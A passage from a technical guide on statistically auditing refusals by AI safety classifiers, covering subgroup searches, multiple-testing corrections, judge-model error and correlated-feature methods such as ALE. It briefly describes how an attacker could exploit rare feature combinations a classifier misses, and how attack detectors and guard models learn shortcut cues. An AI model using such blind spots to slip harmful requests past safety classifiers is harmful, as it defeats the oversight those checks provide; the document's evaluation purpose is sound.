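The sigmoid clearly fits prompt A better, so the auditor should report a gradual decline and its width instead of a jump. For prompt B, the step is ahead by only 2, because a sigmoid that falls entirely between 100 and 120 words fits almost as well. Only tests at lengths between 100 and 120 words could tell the two shapes apart.

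AIC also penalises the step too little, because the auditor finds the step's location by trying every gap. A safer method is to fit both curves to half the runs and compare their log-likelihoods on the other half. Either way, the auditor should fit each prompt separately, because averaging across prompts can hide abrupt switches.

### Searching many subgroups

Twelve yes-or-no tags define 24 subgroups with one condition and 264 with two. Suppose an auditor tests 200 subgroups at the 5% level and none of them differs from the rest. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 will appear to differ. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is more than 99.99%.

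The most dependable remedy is to search for subgroups in one set of prompts and test them on another. When there are too many possible subgroups to list, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest fitting a tree to one part of the data and testing its final groups as candidate subgroups on the other part. In an audit of refusals, the split must keep all versions of a base prompt together. Otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of the prompts used to find the subgroup.

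Before looking at the test set, the auditor writes down the subgroup's description, the feature values between which the jump should occur, the jump's direction and the smallest jump that would count. A rare subgroup may have too few prompts to test. If 2% of 1,000 base prompts belong to it, each half contains only about ten. In that case, the auditor can write new prompts that fit the description.

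If the search leaves several candidate subgroups, the tests still need to be corrected for how many there are. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 subgroups, a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) must be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%, but it misses many real differences.

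The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported subgroups that are false. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × α / m

and reports all the subgroups up to that rank. Suppose the smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.006. With α at 0.05, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125, so the procedure reports four subgroups if no later p-value meets its limit. Bonferroni would report one.

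Cherian and Candès consider the looser standard reasonable for flagging possible faults, because a false alarm does less harm than wrongly certifying a subgroup as safe. They also test whether a difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, not just zero. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, allowing a false discovery rate of 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

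Their proof covers groups that don't overlap, and overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no. It therefore covers the final groups of a tree, which never overlap, but not overlapping subgroups compared by the size of their jumps, although Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no subgroup truly differs, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging any subgroup.

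### Shuffling the curves

A permutation test checks the whole search at once. The auditor leaves the table of tags unchanged and randomly reassigns the response curves among the base prompts, keeping each curve intact, so that any link between tags and curves is due to chance. The auditor then runs the full search on the shuffled data, records the best result, and repeats the process many times. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

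The shuffled searches try as many subgroups as the real one, so this p-value needs no further correction. Moving whole curves also preserves the relations between tags, such as medication prompts being shorter than average. But a small p-value shows only that tags and curves are linked in some way, not that the description names the right tag.

### Why the largest jump shrinks

An auditor who picks the subgroup with the largest measured jump will usually overestimate that jump, because subgroups whose measurement errors inflate the estimate are more likely to rank first. Suppose 200 subgroups all have a true average jump of 0.20, and the auditor measures each with a standard error of 0.07. The largest estimate will average about 0.39, but the same subgroup's jump on new prompts will be about 0.20.

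Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines its size in three ways, two of which matter here. One is the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, which measures how much the reported jump is exaggerated. The other is the gap between that estimate and the largest true value among all the candidates. Testing the winner on fresh data corrects for the first gap but can't show whether another subgroup has a larger jump, so the auditor should also retest the runners-up.

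Auditors who can't collect more prompts can use a formal correction. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, show how to calculate valid intervals for the winner even when the candidates overlap. Such corrections may not remove all the bias. The one in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) removes most of it, but the rest can be about as large as the standard error. Collecting new prompts is simpler and also tests whether the subgroup's description was right.

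### Testing for interactions with PINT

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues published a separate procedure with GADGET, the method that divides prompts using several varied features at once. They call it PINT, for permutation-based interaction detection. It picks out the features that take part in interactions before the tree splitting begins. It needs a table of feature values, an outcome for each row, and a model trained to predict the outcome:

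1. Shuffle the outcomes across the rows and leave the features alone. The features stay correlated with one another, but none of them now predicts the outcome.
2. Train the model again on the shuffled data.
3. For each feature, calculate the risk, which measures how much the individual curves differ in shape from their average.
4. Repeat these steps *s* times, which gives *s* risks per feature in the absence of any real effect.
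5. Calculate each feature's risk for the original model and data.
6. Sort the shuffled risks and find the one at rank (s + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Keep the feature if its original risk is higher.

With 100 shuffles and α at 0.05, PINT selects a feature if its risk exceeds the 96th smallest of its shuffled risks. Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on simulated data with four features, 1,000 times for each strength of effect. When no feature had any effect, PINT selected each one about 5% of the time, as intended. As they strengthened an interaction between two features, PINT almost always selected those two and almost never selected the others.

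PINT also helped when features were correlated. In another simulation, the first and second features interacted, and the third was nearly a copy of the second. Without PINT, GADGET sometimes split on the third feature. PINT correctly excluded that feature, so the trees no longer split on it.

Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. Its rate of false detections can exceed α when features are strongly dependent and the model learns a spurious effect more easily than the true one.

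Step 2 requires retraining, and an auditor can't retrain someone else's classifier. The auditor could train a stand-in model to predict the classifier's decisions from the tags and apply PINT to that, but the result would describe the stand-in rather than the classifier. Herbinger and colleagues note the same limitation in their COMPAS example, where they trained a model on the commercial system's scores and drew no conclusions about the system itself.

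PINT suits logs with one row per prompt. If the data contain several edited versions of each base prompt, shuffling whole curves is better, because shuffling single rows would separate versions of the same base prompt.

### Edited versions are not independent evidence

Ten rewordings of the paracetamol question tell an auditor less than ten different questions about medication. If something peculiar to the original question triggers a refusal, it probably triggers one in most of the rewordings too. Let ρ be the correlation between results for two rewordings of the same base prompt. For estimating an average refusal rate, *N* prompts with *m* versions of each base prompt are worth about

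N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5:

| Base prompts | Rewordings of each | Total prompts | Worth in independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 38 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |

Doubling the number of base prompts doubles the evidence, but doubling the number of rewordings adds almost none. However many rewordings are used, the 20 base prompts can't provide more evidence than 40 independent prompts would.

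Clustered standard errors take this into account. Miller adds a term for how far results in the same group move together:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

Here *n* is the total number of results, s_ic is result *i* in group *c*, and s̄ is the overall mean. On MGSM, a test that translates the same maths problems into many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary one. An auditor who varies the language of each base prompt has data structured like MGSM's.

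A bootstrap can do the same job. It draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies between them. Each draw must take a whole base prompt with all its versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. With few base prompts, neither method is fully reliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from clustered standard errors also missed the true value too often in small samples, and they prefer Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly.

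The simplest way to test a jump is to reduce each base prompt to one number, the change in its refusal probability across the gap chosen in advance. The auditor shouldn't use each prompt's largest step, because noise inflates it. Suppose 30 new prompts in the subgroup have a mean change of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and 30 comparison prompts have a mean of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference is 0.49, with a standard error of √(0.30²/30 + 0.15²/30) = 0.06. The subgroup's mean shows that the jump is real, and the difference shows that it is larger in the subgroup than among the comparison prompts.

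This also reduces the number of runs needed. An auditor may need 94 runs per point to get the full curve of one prompt, but can spread the runs over many prompts to estimate a subgroup's average. In Miller's example, the probabilities for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, while using the same number of runs on twice as many questions halves it.

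### When the judge errs more in one subgroup

If a language model labels the replies, its mistakes become part of the measured refusal rate. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and q₀ the share of real answers that it labels as answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the measured rate and the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

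p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a system refuses 20% of prompts on every topic and the judge correctly labels 95% of refusals. The judge also mislabels some answers as refusals: 2% on most topics, but 20% on medication, because good answers about medication often contain warnings. The measured refusal rate is then 35% for medication and 20.6% for other topics, although the true rate is 20% for both.

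Correcting both rates with the judge's average error widens the false gap from 14 points to 16. If a fifth of the prompts concern medication, the judge mislabels 5.6% of answers on average, and the corrected rates are 33% for medication and 17% for other topics. Correcting the medication rate with the judge's error rates for medication gives (0.35 − 0.20)/0.75 = 20%, the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in content moderation, where a single correction is wrong if the labeller makes more errors on high-risk, widely viewed posts.

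Auditors therefore need human labels for replies from each subgroup they report. These labels must cover both sides of the jump, because alarming words may lead the chat model to add warnings that the judge mistakes for refusals. The correction needs a reasonably good judge, since dividing by 0.75 enlarges the sampling error by a third, but dividing by 0.3 more than triples it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and adds that reusing one set of error rates for several chat models assumes the judge errs equally often on all of them.

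The auditor can quickly check a jump by having a second judge model label the same replies. When Larsen replaced one judge model with another for the same Llama replies, the share of prompts with more than one label fell from 32% to 27.3%. If a jump appears under only one judge, the auditor needs human labels before reporting it.

### A finding holds for one version

A jump can move or disappear when an operator changes the chat model, the classifier, the threshold or the system prompt. This risk is greatest for classifiers that take the chat model's activations as input, because updating the model changes those activations.

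Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that risk in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings produced by two Qwen models, using 10,000 comments from news sites. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. They report that ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of guessing, at a noise level of 0.02. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so an operator monitoring confidence might not have noticed the failure.

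The experiment simulated updates by adding noise to embeddings instead of comparing embeddings from two real versions of a model. The noise was also large, turning each embedding by about 31° rather than the roughly 1° that Sahoo and colleagues give. Their formula adds noise of 0.02 separately to each of 896 coordinates, which totals 0.02 × √896 = 0.60 times the length of the embedding.

Their formulas are also hard to reconcile with the near-guessing performance they report after shifting every embedding in the same direction. Such a shift adds almost the same amount to every comment's score, so it should barely change the ranking that ROC-AUC measures. The paper is a good reason to retest a classifier after an update, but its figures are weak evidence of how much a real update would affect performance.

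A small retest could run 20 base prompts on both sides of the gap, ten times each, for a total of 400 runs. The auditor should first compare two batches from the same version, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, to learn how much results differ when nothing has changed. To claim that an update has removed a jump, the auditor needs an interval for the jump's size that lies entirely within limits set beforehand, such as −0.1 to 0.1. A nonsignificant result may only mean that there were too few prompts.

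### What to report for each subgroup

- the subgroup's description, the varied feature, and the gap and direction of the jump
- the numbers of base prompts, versions and runs per version
- the average change on new prompts, with an interval clustered by base prompt, beside the estimate from the search
- the same change for comparison prompts outside the subgroup
- whether a step or a sigmoid fits better, and how finely the auditor tested around the change
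- how many subgroups the search tried, and the correction used
- the judge's error rates within the subgroup, on both sides of the gap
- the dates, model and classifier versions, system prompt, threshold and temperature

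## How correlated features mislead the screening

Two features are correlated if they tend to occur together in the prompts, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Alarming words and requests for instructions are probably correlated, since a question about how to make a poison contains both. An auditor who averages refusal rates over logged prompts may attribute refusals to the words when the requests caused them. Editing the prompts to vary one feature without the other avoids that mistake, but it can find sharp changes in refusals at combinations of features that users rarely write.

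### Refusals that another feature causes

Suppose classifier A gives every prompt a refusal probability of 0.1, plus 0.7 if the prompt asks for instructions. Alarming words have no effect. The auditor has 500 logged prompts, 100 for each number of alarming words:

| Alarming words | Prompts asking for instructions | Average over logged prompts | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 100 | 0.135 | 0.45 |
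| 1 | 20 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 50 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 80 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 95 of 100 | 0.765 | 0.45 |

With four words, for example, the average refusal probability over logged prompts is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.765. This average rises by 0.63 from the top of the table to the bottom, although the words did not raise any prompt's refusal probability. If the auditor instead edits the words in each prompt and leaves the request unchanged, every response curve is flat, at 0.1 or 0.8. Half of the 500 prompts ask for instructions, so the average curve is flat at 0.45.

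Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, sets the two averages side by side. With z for the number of alarming words and c for everything else about the prompt, the average curve weights the refusal probability f(z, c) by p(c), as before. The average over logged prompts uses p(c | z) instead:

M(z) = ∫ f(z, c) p(c | z) dc

The conditional curve averages over whatever prompts happen to have z alarming words, so the mix of prompts changes along the axis. Statisticians call it conditional because it uses the distribution p(c | z), and they call the average curve marginal because it uses p(c). Confusingly, Apley calls a plot of the conditional average a "marginal plot", or M plot. Apley compares the plot's fault to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of a variable left out of the analysis is attributed to one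 that was included.

In any search of refusal rates in logs, a feature can be associated with refusals because it occurs alongside other features that cause them. Campbell and colleagues found a higher refusal rate for prompts containing "exploit" in the cyber defence competition, but students who wrote the word may also have asked for riskier things, so we can't tell from the refusal rate how much the word itself contributed.

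M(z) is still useful to an operator who wants to know which users are refused most often. Under classifier A, people who write four alarming words are refused 76.5% of the time. But it would be wrong to advise them to choose milder words, since that would not change how often they are refused.

A table of each tag against the others shows where this can happen. In the log above, the Pearson correlation between the number of alarming words in a prompt and whether it asks for instructions is 0.68. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on that figure alone, because it measures only straight-line relations. If 90% of prompts with zero or four alarming words asked for instructions, 50% of those with one or three, and 10% of those with two, the correlation would be exactly zero even though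 the features were strongly dependent.

### A jump that ordinary traffic rarely meets

Classifier B is the same as classifier A, except that it gives a refusal probability of 0.9 to prompts that contain four alarming words and no request for instructions.

| Base prompts | 0 to 3 alarming words | 4 alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| 250 that don't ask for instructions | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 250 that ask for instructions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
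| Average curve | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Half the response curves now jump by 0.80, and the average curve rises by 0.40. But only five of the 500 logged prompts have the combination that triggers the jump. The auditor had to write the four-word version of each of the other 245 prompts that contain no request.

In real traffic, the combination would probably be even rarer. If one prompt in 100 has four alarming words and 5% of those make no request, one prompt in 2,000 has the combination. The exception in classifier B then raises the overall refusal rate by 0.04 percentage points. An auditor who reported a jump of 0.80 in half of all prompts, without saying how often users write such prompts, would badly misrepresent what users experience.

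### Is the jump real?

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against using response curves and average curves when features are correlated, because both require extrapolating to combinations of features that hardly appear in the model's data. In their example, a medical model has sex and pregnancy among its inputs, so changing one input at a time can produce records of pregnant men.

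In one simulation, the outcome depended on one feature, x₁, plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were each trained on 200 points. Where there were data, x₂ had little effect on the forests' predictions. Where x₁ was high and x₂ low, or the reverse, there were almost no data, and each tree had to base its prediction on points from one end of the data or the other. In some trees, x₂ determined which end, so x₂ seemed to matter. When neural networks were trained on fresh samples, their predictions differed from one network to another far more in these regions than near the data.

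Hooker and Mentch judge the curves against the true relation between features and outcome, but an auditor studies the classifier itself. If a forest's prediction changes with x₂ in a corner with no data, a curve that shows the change describes the forest correctly.

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) isolates the disagreement with an example that uses a known formula instead of a trained model. Two of its inputs, x₁ and x₃, are almost equal in all the data. When x₁ is positive and x₃ is negative, the formula gives a deep dip, but the data never contain that combination. Most individual curves for x₁ include the dip, because each curve changes x₁ and holds x₃ fixed. Gkolemis and colleagues call the resulting plot "completely misleading". But the formula does return those low values to anyone who enters such a combination of inputs.

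*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice between the marginal and conditional distributions depends on the application. The paper studies Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and can also use either distribution. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on LendingClub data to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one gives credit to features merely correlated with those the model uses.

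Another experiment simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, then tested how well the rankings identified those 40. The conditional ranking found more of them. The model had often picked one gene from a group of similar ones, and it was used only to learn about biology. Someone trying to get a harmless question past a classifier is instead like the loan applicant, because changing a feature helps only if the classifier uses it.

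Researchers still disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a review from July 2026, cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as recommending the marginal version for almost all uses, and Aas, Jullum and Løland as preferring the conditional one in risk management. But most of the disagreement is about explaining data or individual predictions. For an auditor who can query the system, the case for the marginal version seems much stronger. Molnar and colleagues, who generally treat extrapolation as a pitfall, accept that it can be the correct choice for studying how a model responds outside its data.

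The objection is still right on two points. A jump in a region with little training data may be an accident of training, as the disagreement between Hooker and Mentch's networks suggests. Such a jump could disappear when the operator retrains the classifier. The auditor also rarely knows where those regions are, because the operator usually keeps the training data private, and a combination that is rare in the auditor's log may be common in that data.

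Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each curve as a solid line over values that plausibly occur with the prompt's other features, and as a dotted line elsewhere. For classifier B, the curve of a prompt without a request would be solid from zero to three words and dotted from three to four. The dotted section would still show the jump but mark it as rare.

They warn against averaging only the solid parts of the curves, and classifier A shows why. Suppose a point on a prompt's curve counts as solid if at least 10% of the logged prompts with that number of words share the prompt's answer to "does it ask for instructions?" At zero words, only prompts without a request remain, with an average of 0.10. At four words, only prompts with a request remain, with an average of 0.80. The average rises by 0.70 although every curve is flat, so averaging only the solid parts makes the original mistake worse.

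All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that someone can alter a model so that its partial dependence plots mislead.

### Why rare combinations matter to a red team

A fault that affects one prompt in 2,000 has little effect on the overall refusal rate, so an analyst predicting next month's rate can reasonably ignore it. But if that fault makes the classifier miss a rare kind of harmful request, an attacker who discovers it could send only requests of that kind. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar point about deployed models in general, whose users and regulators may want to know how the models handle hypothetical cases unlike the data.

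The example of pregnant men also applies poorly to text. A hospital's records won't contain any pregnant men, but anyone can type four alarming words without asking for instructions. The edited prompt does have to make sense, because the auditor learns little from a refusal if adding a fourth alarming word turns a question into gibberish.

False refusals at rare combinations can also matter, because they may repeatedly affect the same people. A crime novelist or a nurse on a poisons helpline might write prompts every day that contain many alarming words but don't ask for instructions. Either could encounter the jump in classifier B more often in a week than most users would in years.

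The auditor should therefore report the size of each jump and how often real prompts reach it as separate figures. Which figure matters more depends on the reader.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), makes only small edits to prompts that already lie near the value in question. It has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins, with ends z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on.
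2. For each logged prompt, find the refusal probability with the feature at the upper and lower ends of the prompt's own bin, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add the averages up from left to right.

If bin j contains n_j prompts, the curve at the end of bin k is

ALE(z_k) = Σ_(j=1 to k) (1/n_j) Σ_(i in bin j) [f(z_j, cᵢ) − f(z_(j−1), cᵢ)]

Apley then shifts the whole curve so that its mean over the logged prompts is zero.

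The subtraction removes the influence of correlated features. Under classifier A, a prompt that asks for instructions has a refusal probability of 0.8 whether it contains three alarming words or four, and a prompt that doesn't ask for instructions has a probability of 0.1 in both cases. Both differences are zero, so the ALE curve is flat even though the mix of prompts changes with the number of alarming words.

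Under classifier B, the differences in the first three bins are still zero. The last bin runs from three to four words. Apley's bins include their upper end but not their lower one, so it contains the 100 prompts with four words, and the auditor compares each with a version that has three. Of these, 95 ask for instructions and don't change, while the other five change by 0.80:

(95 × 0 + 5 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.04

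The ALE curve therefore stays flat up to three words and rises by 0.04 at the fourth. After centring, its value is −0.008 up to three words and 0.032 at four.

That small step is the right answer for ordinary traffic. It also depends on which prompts the auditor puts in the last bin, which is easy to overlook when a feature takes only a few values. If the auditor also put the prompts with three words in that bin and tested the effect of adding a word to them, 25 of the 200 prompts would change and the step would be 0.10.

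Apley tested the method on simulated data in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂² and the two features were strongly correlated. A decision tree fitted to 200 points gave an average curve for x₁ that was much too high at low values, because the tree had overestimated the outcome in a corner of the feature space with no data. The M plots for the two features looked almost alike, since each combined the effects of both. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. In all 50 repetitions with neural networks, the ALE curves were again close to the true effects, while many of the average curves were useless as guides to them.

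ALE also needs fewer queries. It takes two per prompt regardless of the number of bins, while an average curve takes one per prompt for every grid value. For the 500 prompts above, ALE needs 1,000 queries and the average curve needs 2,500. With 50 grid values, the average curve would need 25 times as many queries as ALE.

When features both interact and correlate strongly, no single curve reliably summarizes a feature's effect. If a model outputs the product x₁x₂ of two features with correlation ρ, the average curve for x₁ is flat at zero, but the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley doubts that either curve is more meaningful than the other and advises looking at the two features together.

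### Adding the spread: RHALE

Like the average curve, an ALE curve can hide large differences between prompts. Gkolemis and colleagues therefore add the standard deviation of the local effects to the plot. They call the method robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE, or RHALE. At a value z it is

σ(z) = √E[(s(z, c) − μ(z))² | z]

where s(z, c) is the slope of one prompt's response curve and μ(z) is the average slope at z. In the last bin of classifier B, five differences of 0.80 and 95 of zero have a standard deviation of about 0.175, more than four times their mean. That ought to send an auditor back to the individual prompts. RHALE also plots the distribution of the effects in each bin, where the five would stand apart.

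RHALE's other addition is to choose the bins automatically. Narrow bins contain few prompts, so their averages are noisy, while wide bins can blur where the effect changes. RHALE looks for the division that keeps the spread within bins low, and it requires a minimum number of prompts in each bin, typically a twentieth of the data, or 25 in a sample of 500.

Gkolemis and colleagues calculate each slope as an exact derivative at the original data point. A classifier's output has no derivative with respect to a prompt's length or number of alarming words, so the auditor must instead edit the prompt to move the feature to each end of its bin. In a wide bin, say from 40 to 200 words, those edits are large and reintroduce the extrapolation.

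Exact derivatives also miss jumps. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome changes by 10 times X₂ when X₃ crosses zero. RHALE finds no effect of X₃ and no spread, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the switch. Gkolemis and colleagues accept this result and treat the switch as part of the effect of X₂. For an auditor looking for switches, missing this one is a serious failure, and another reason to use plain differences between neighbouring values.

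### Conditional subgroups

The conditional subgroup approach divides the prompts into groups within which the varied feature is no longer strongly correlated with the others, then edits that feature only within each group. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes the approach's original use, which was to measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values within each group and seeing how much the model's error grows. Molnar and colleagues note that the approach also works for effect curves.

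In the example, the obvious groups are the 250 prompts that ask for instructions and the 250 that don't. Under classifier A, the curve is flat in both groups. Under classifier B, the result depends on how rare a value the auditor allows. Only 2% of the prompts that don't ask for instructions have four alarming words. If the auditor edits prompts only to values found in at least 5% of their group, the curve for this group stops at three words and doesn't show the jump. With a 1% limit, the curve includes the jump.

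REPID would find different groups from these. It separates prompts whose response curves differ in shape, so it would leave classifier A's prompts undivided. Conditional subgroups depend on how the features occur together in the data, so they would be the same for both classifiers.

The method assumes that the data fall into such groups and that each group is large enough to analyse. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle. The requirement is hard to meet with prompts because the number of alarming words may be correlated with topic, length, tone, language and source all at once. Even five yes-or-no tags make 32 groups, with an average of about 16 of the 500 prompts in each.

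For classifier B, the methods give very different results for the step from three alarming words to four:

| Method | Question it answers | Result | What it needs from the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over logged prompts | How often does the system refuse people who write this many alarming words? | +0.145 | A log and a count of the words |
| Response curves | What would happen to this prompt if only the words changed? | +0.80 for half the prompts, 0 for the rest | An edited version at every value |
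| ALE | What does one word change, on average, for prompts that already have about this many? | +0.04 | An ordered feature, and enough real prompts near every value |
| RHALE | How much does that change vary between prompts? | +0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.175 | The same, with enough prompts in each bin to estimate a spread |
| Conditional subgroups | What do the words change within a group, over values that occur there? | None or +0.80 without a request, 0 with one | Tags that separate the groups, and enough prompts in each |

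Response curves are the best tool for finding jumps, because the other methods can average out a rare jump or omit it. ALE is a useful second calculation, since it weights each jump by how often real prompts come near it.

### Correlated tags in a subgroup's description

Editing a feature removes its correlation with the other features, but the tags that describe the base prompts remain correlated. If most medication prompts in the set are also questions, the auditor may attribute a jump in refusals to the question form when it is due to the medication topic.

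A tag that is easy to record has an unfair advantage here. Take the earlier set of 100 prompts, in which the third alarming word causes a jump in all 20 about medication and in none of the others. Suppose that 19 of the 20 end in a question mark, as do four of the other 80. A program can record question marks without error. A language model assigns the topics, and it misses two of the medication prompts and wrongly adds four others. The shortcut formula for the risk, k(n − k)/n × 0.675, then gives:

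| Split | Risk of the two groups | Share of the original 10.8 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a question mark | 2.2 + 0.7 = 2.9 | 73% |
| Tagged as medication | 2.2 + 1.3 = 3.5 | 67% |

REPID would split on the question mark even though it has no effect. Shuffling the curves wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would new prompts from the same source, because the medication prompts would again mostly be questions.

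### Correlated features in safety data

When features are correlated in an auditor's prompts, the auditor may attribute a change in refusals to the wrong feature. Correlations in the classifier's training data can also cause real faults, because the classifier may learn to react to a feature that merely accompanied harmful requests.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found strong correlations of this kind in public data. The study combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts, to train classifiers that detect attacks from a chat model's internal activations. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. For prompts from these eleven datasets, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. A classifier could do well by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless.

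The prompts' source datasets were very easy to recognise. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A simple classifier using these features identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 89.1% using the raw activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

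To find out which features the attack detector used as shortcuts, Fomin retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If w_j is feature j's weight in the full detector and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i, the retention score is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all i

A feature that signals attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) scored below the threshold of 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. Simply comparing how often each feature appeared in malicious and benign prompts would not have flagged six of the 14 as suspicious.

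The 28% is a rough figure. It ranges from 14% to 56% as the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and for a second chat model, Gemma, it was 44% at the same threshold of 0.5. The score may also be too high, because it takes the worst of many ratios. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can shift weight from one to the other even if neither is tied to a dataset.

Testing the detector on an unfamiliar source gives more direct evidence of harm. It correctly passed 99.2% of a test set of emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but only 82.6% of Enron emails when its training data included none. The two sets of emails were not identical, but the difference suggests that false alarms on this ordinary kind of text rose from under 1% to about 17%. Across all the datasets, the probability that the detector ranked a random malicious prompt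 above a random benign one fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 shortcuts caused this drop, since removing them barely changed the result.

An auditor who takes harmful base prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another creates the same problem. Length, formatting and tone will differ between the datasets, so a subgroup described as "short prompts without punctuation" may just be the prompts from one of them.

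Guard models that judge replies can learn a shortcut from the way developers assemble training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two widely used training sets and found that, among replies to harmful prompts, refusal wording appeared almost only in those labelled harmless. Guards can therefore treat such wording as a sign that a reply is harmless, whatever else it contains. This weakness was much smaller in two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe replies.

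## Writing test prompts that separate correlated features

If every medication prompt in a set is short and every other prompt is long, no analysis of that set can show whether topic or length causes a jump in refusals, because both explanations fit every result. To separate the two, the auditor has to write some long prompts about medication and some short ones about other things.

### Counting the overlap

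Most real sets contain a few exceptions. An overlap table counts the prompts with each combination of two features, as in this invented set of 100:

| Topic | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 48 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 48 |

Every row and column adds up to 50, so the correlation between topic and length is

r = (48 × 48 − 2 × 2) / (50 × 50) = 0.92

The variance inflation factor (VIF) is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of each feature's estimated effect:

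VIF = 1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.846) = 6.5

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so the auditor would need about 650 prompts with this mix to estimate either effect as precisely as with 100 prompts spread evenly over the four cells.

The same factor comes out of a direct calculation. To estimate the effect of topic at a fixed length, the auditor compares medication with other topics among the short prompts, does the same among the long ones, and averages the two differences. If results within a cell have variance σ², the variance of that average is

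- uneven set: ¼ × 2 × σ² × (1/48 + 1/2) = 0.26σ²
- even set: ¼ × 2 × σ² × (1/25 + 1/25) = 0.04σ²

In the uneven set, nearly all the variance of the estimated effect comes from the two cells with only two prompts each. If σ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.15 in the uneven set and 0.06 in the even one, so a true effect of 0.20 would be hard to detect with the uneven set but clear with the even one.

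Adding ten new prompts to each sparse cell therefore cuts the variance to a fifth. The auditor would have to collect 400 more prompts from the original source to get the same improvement.

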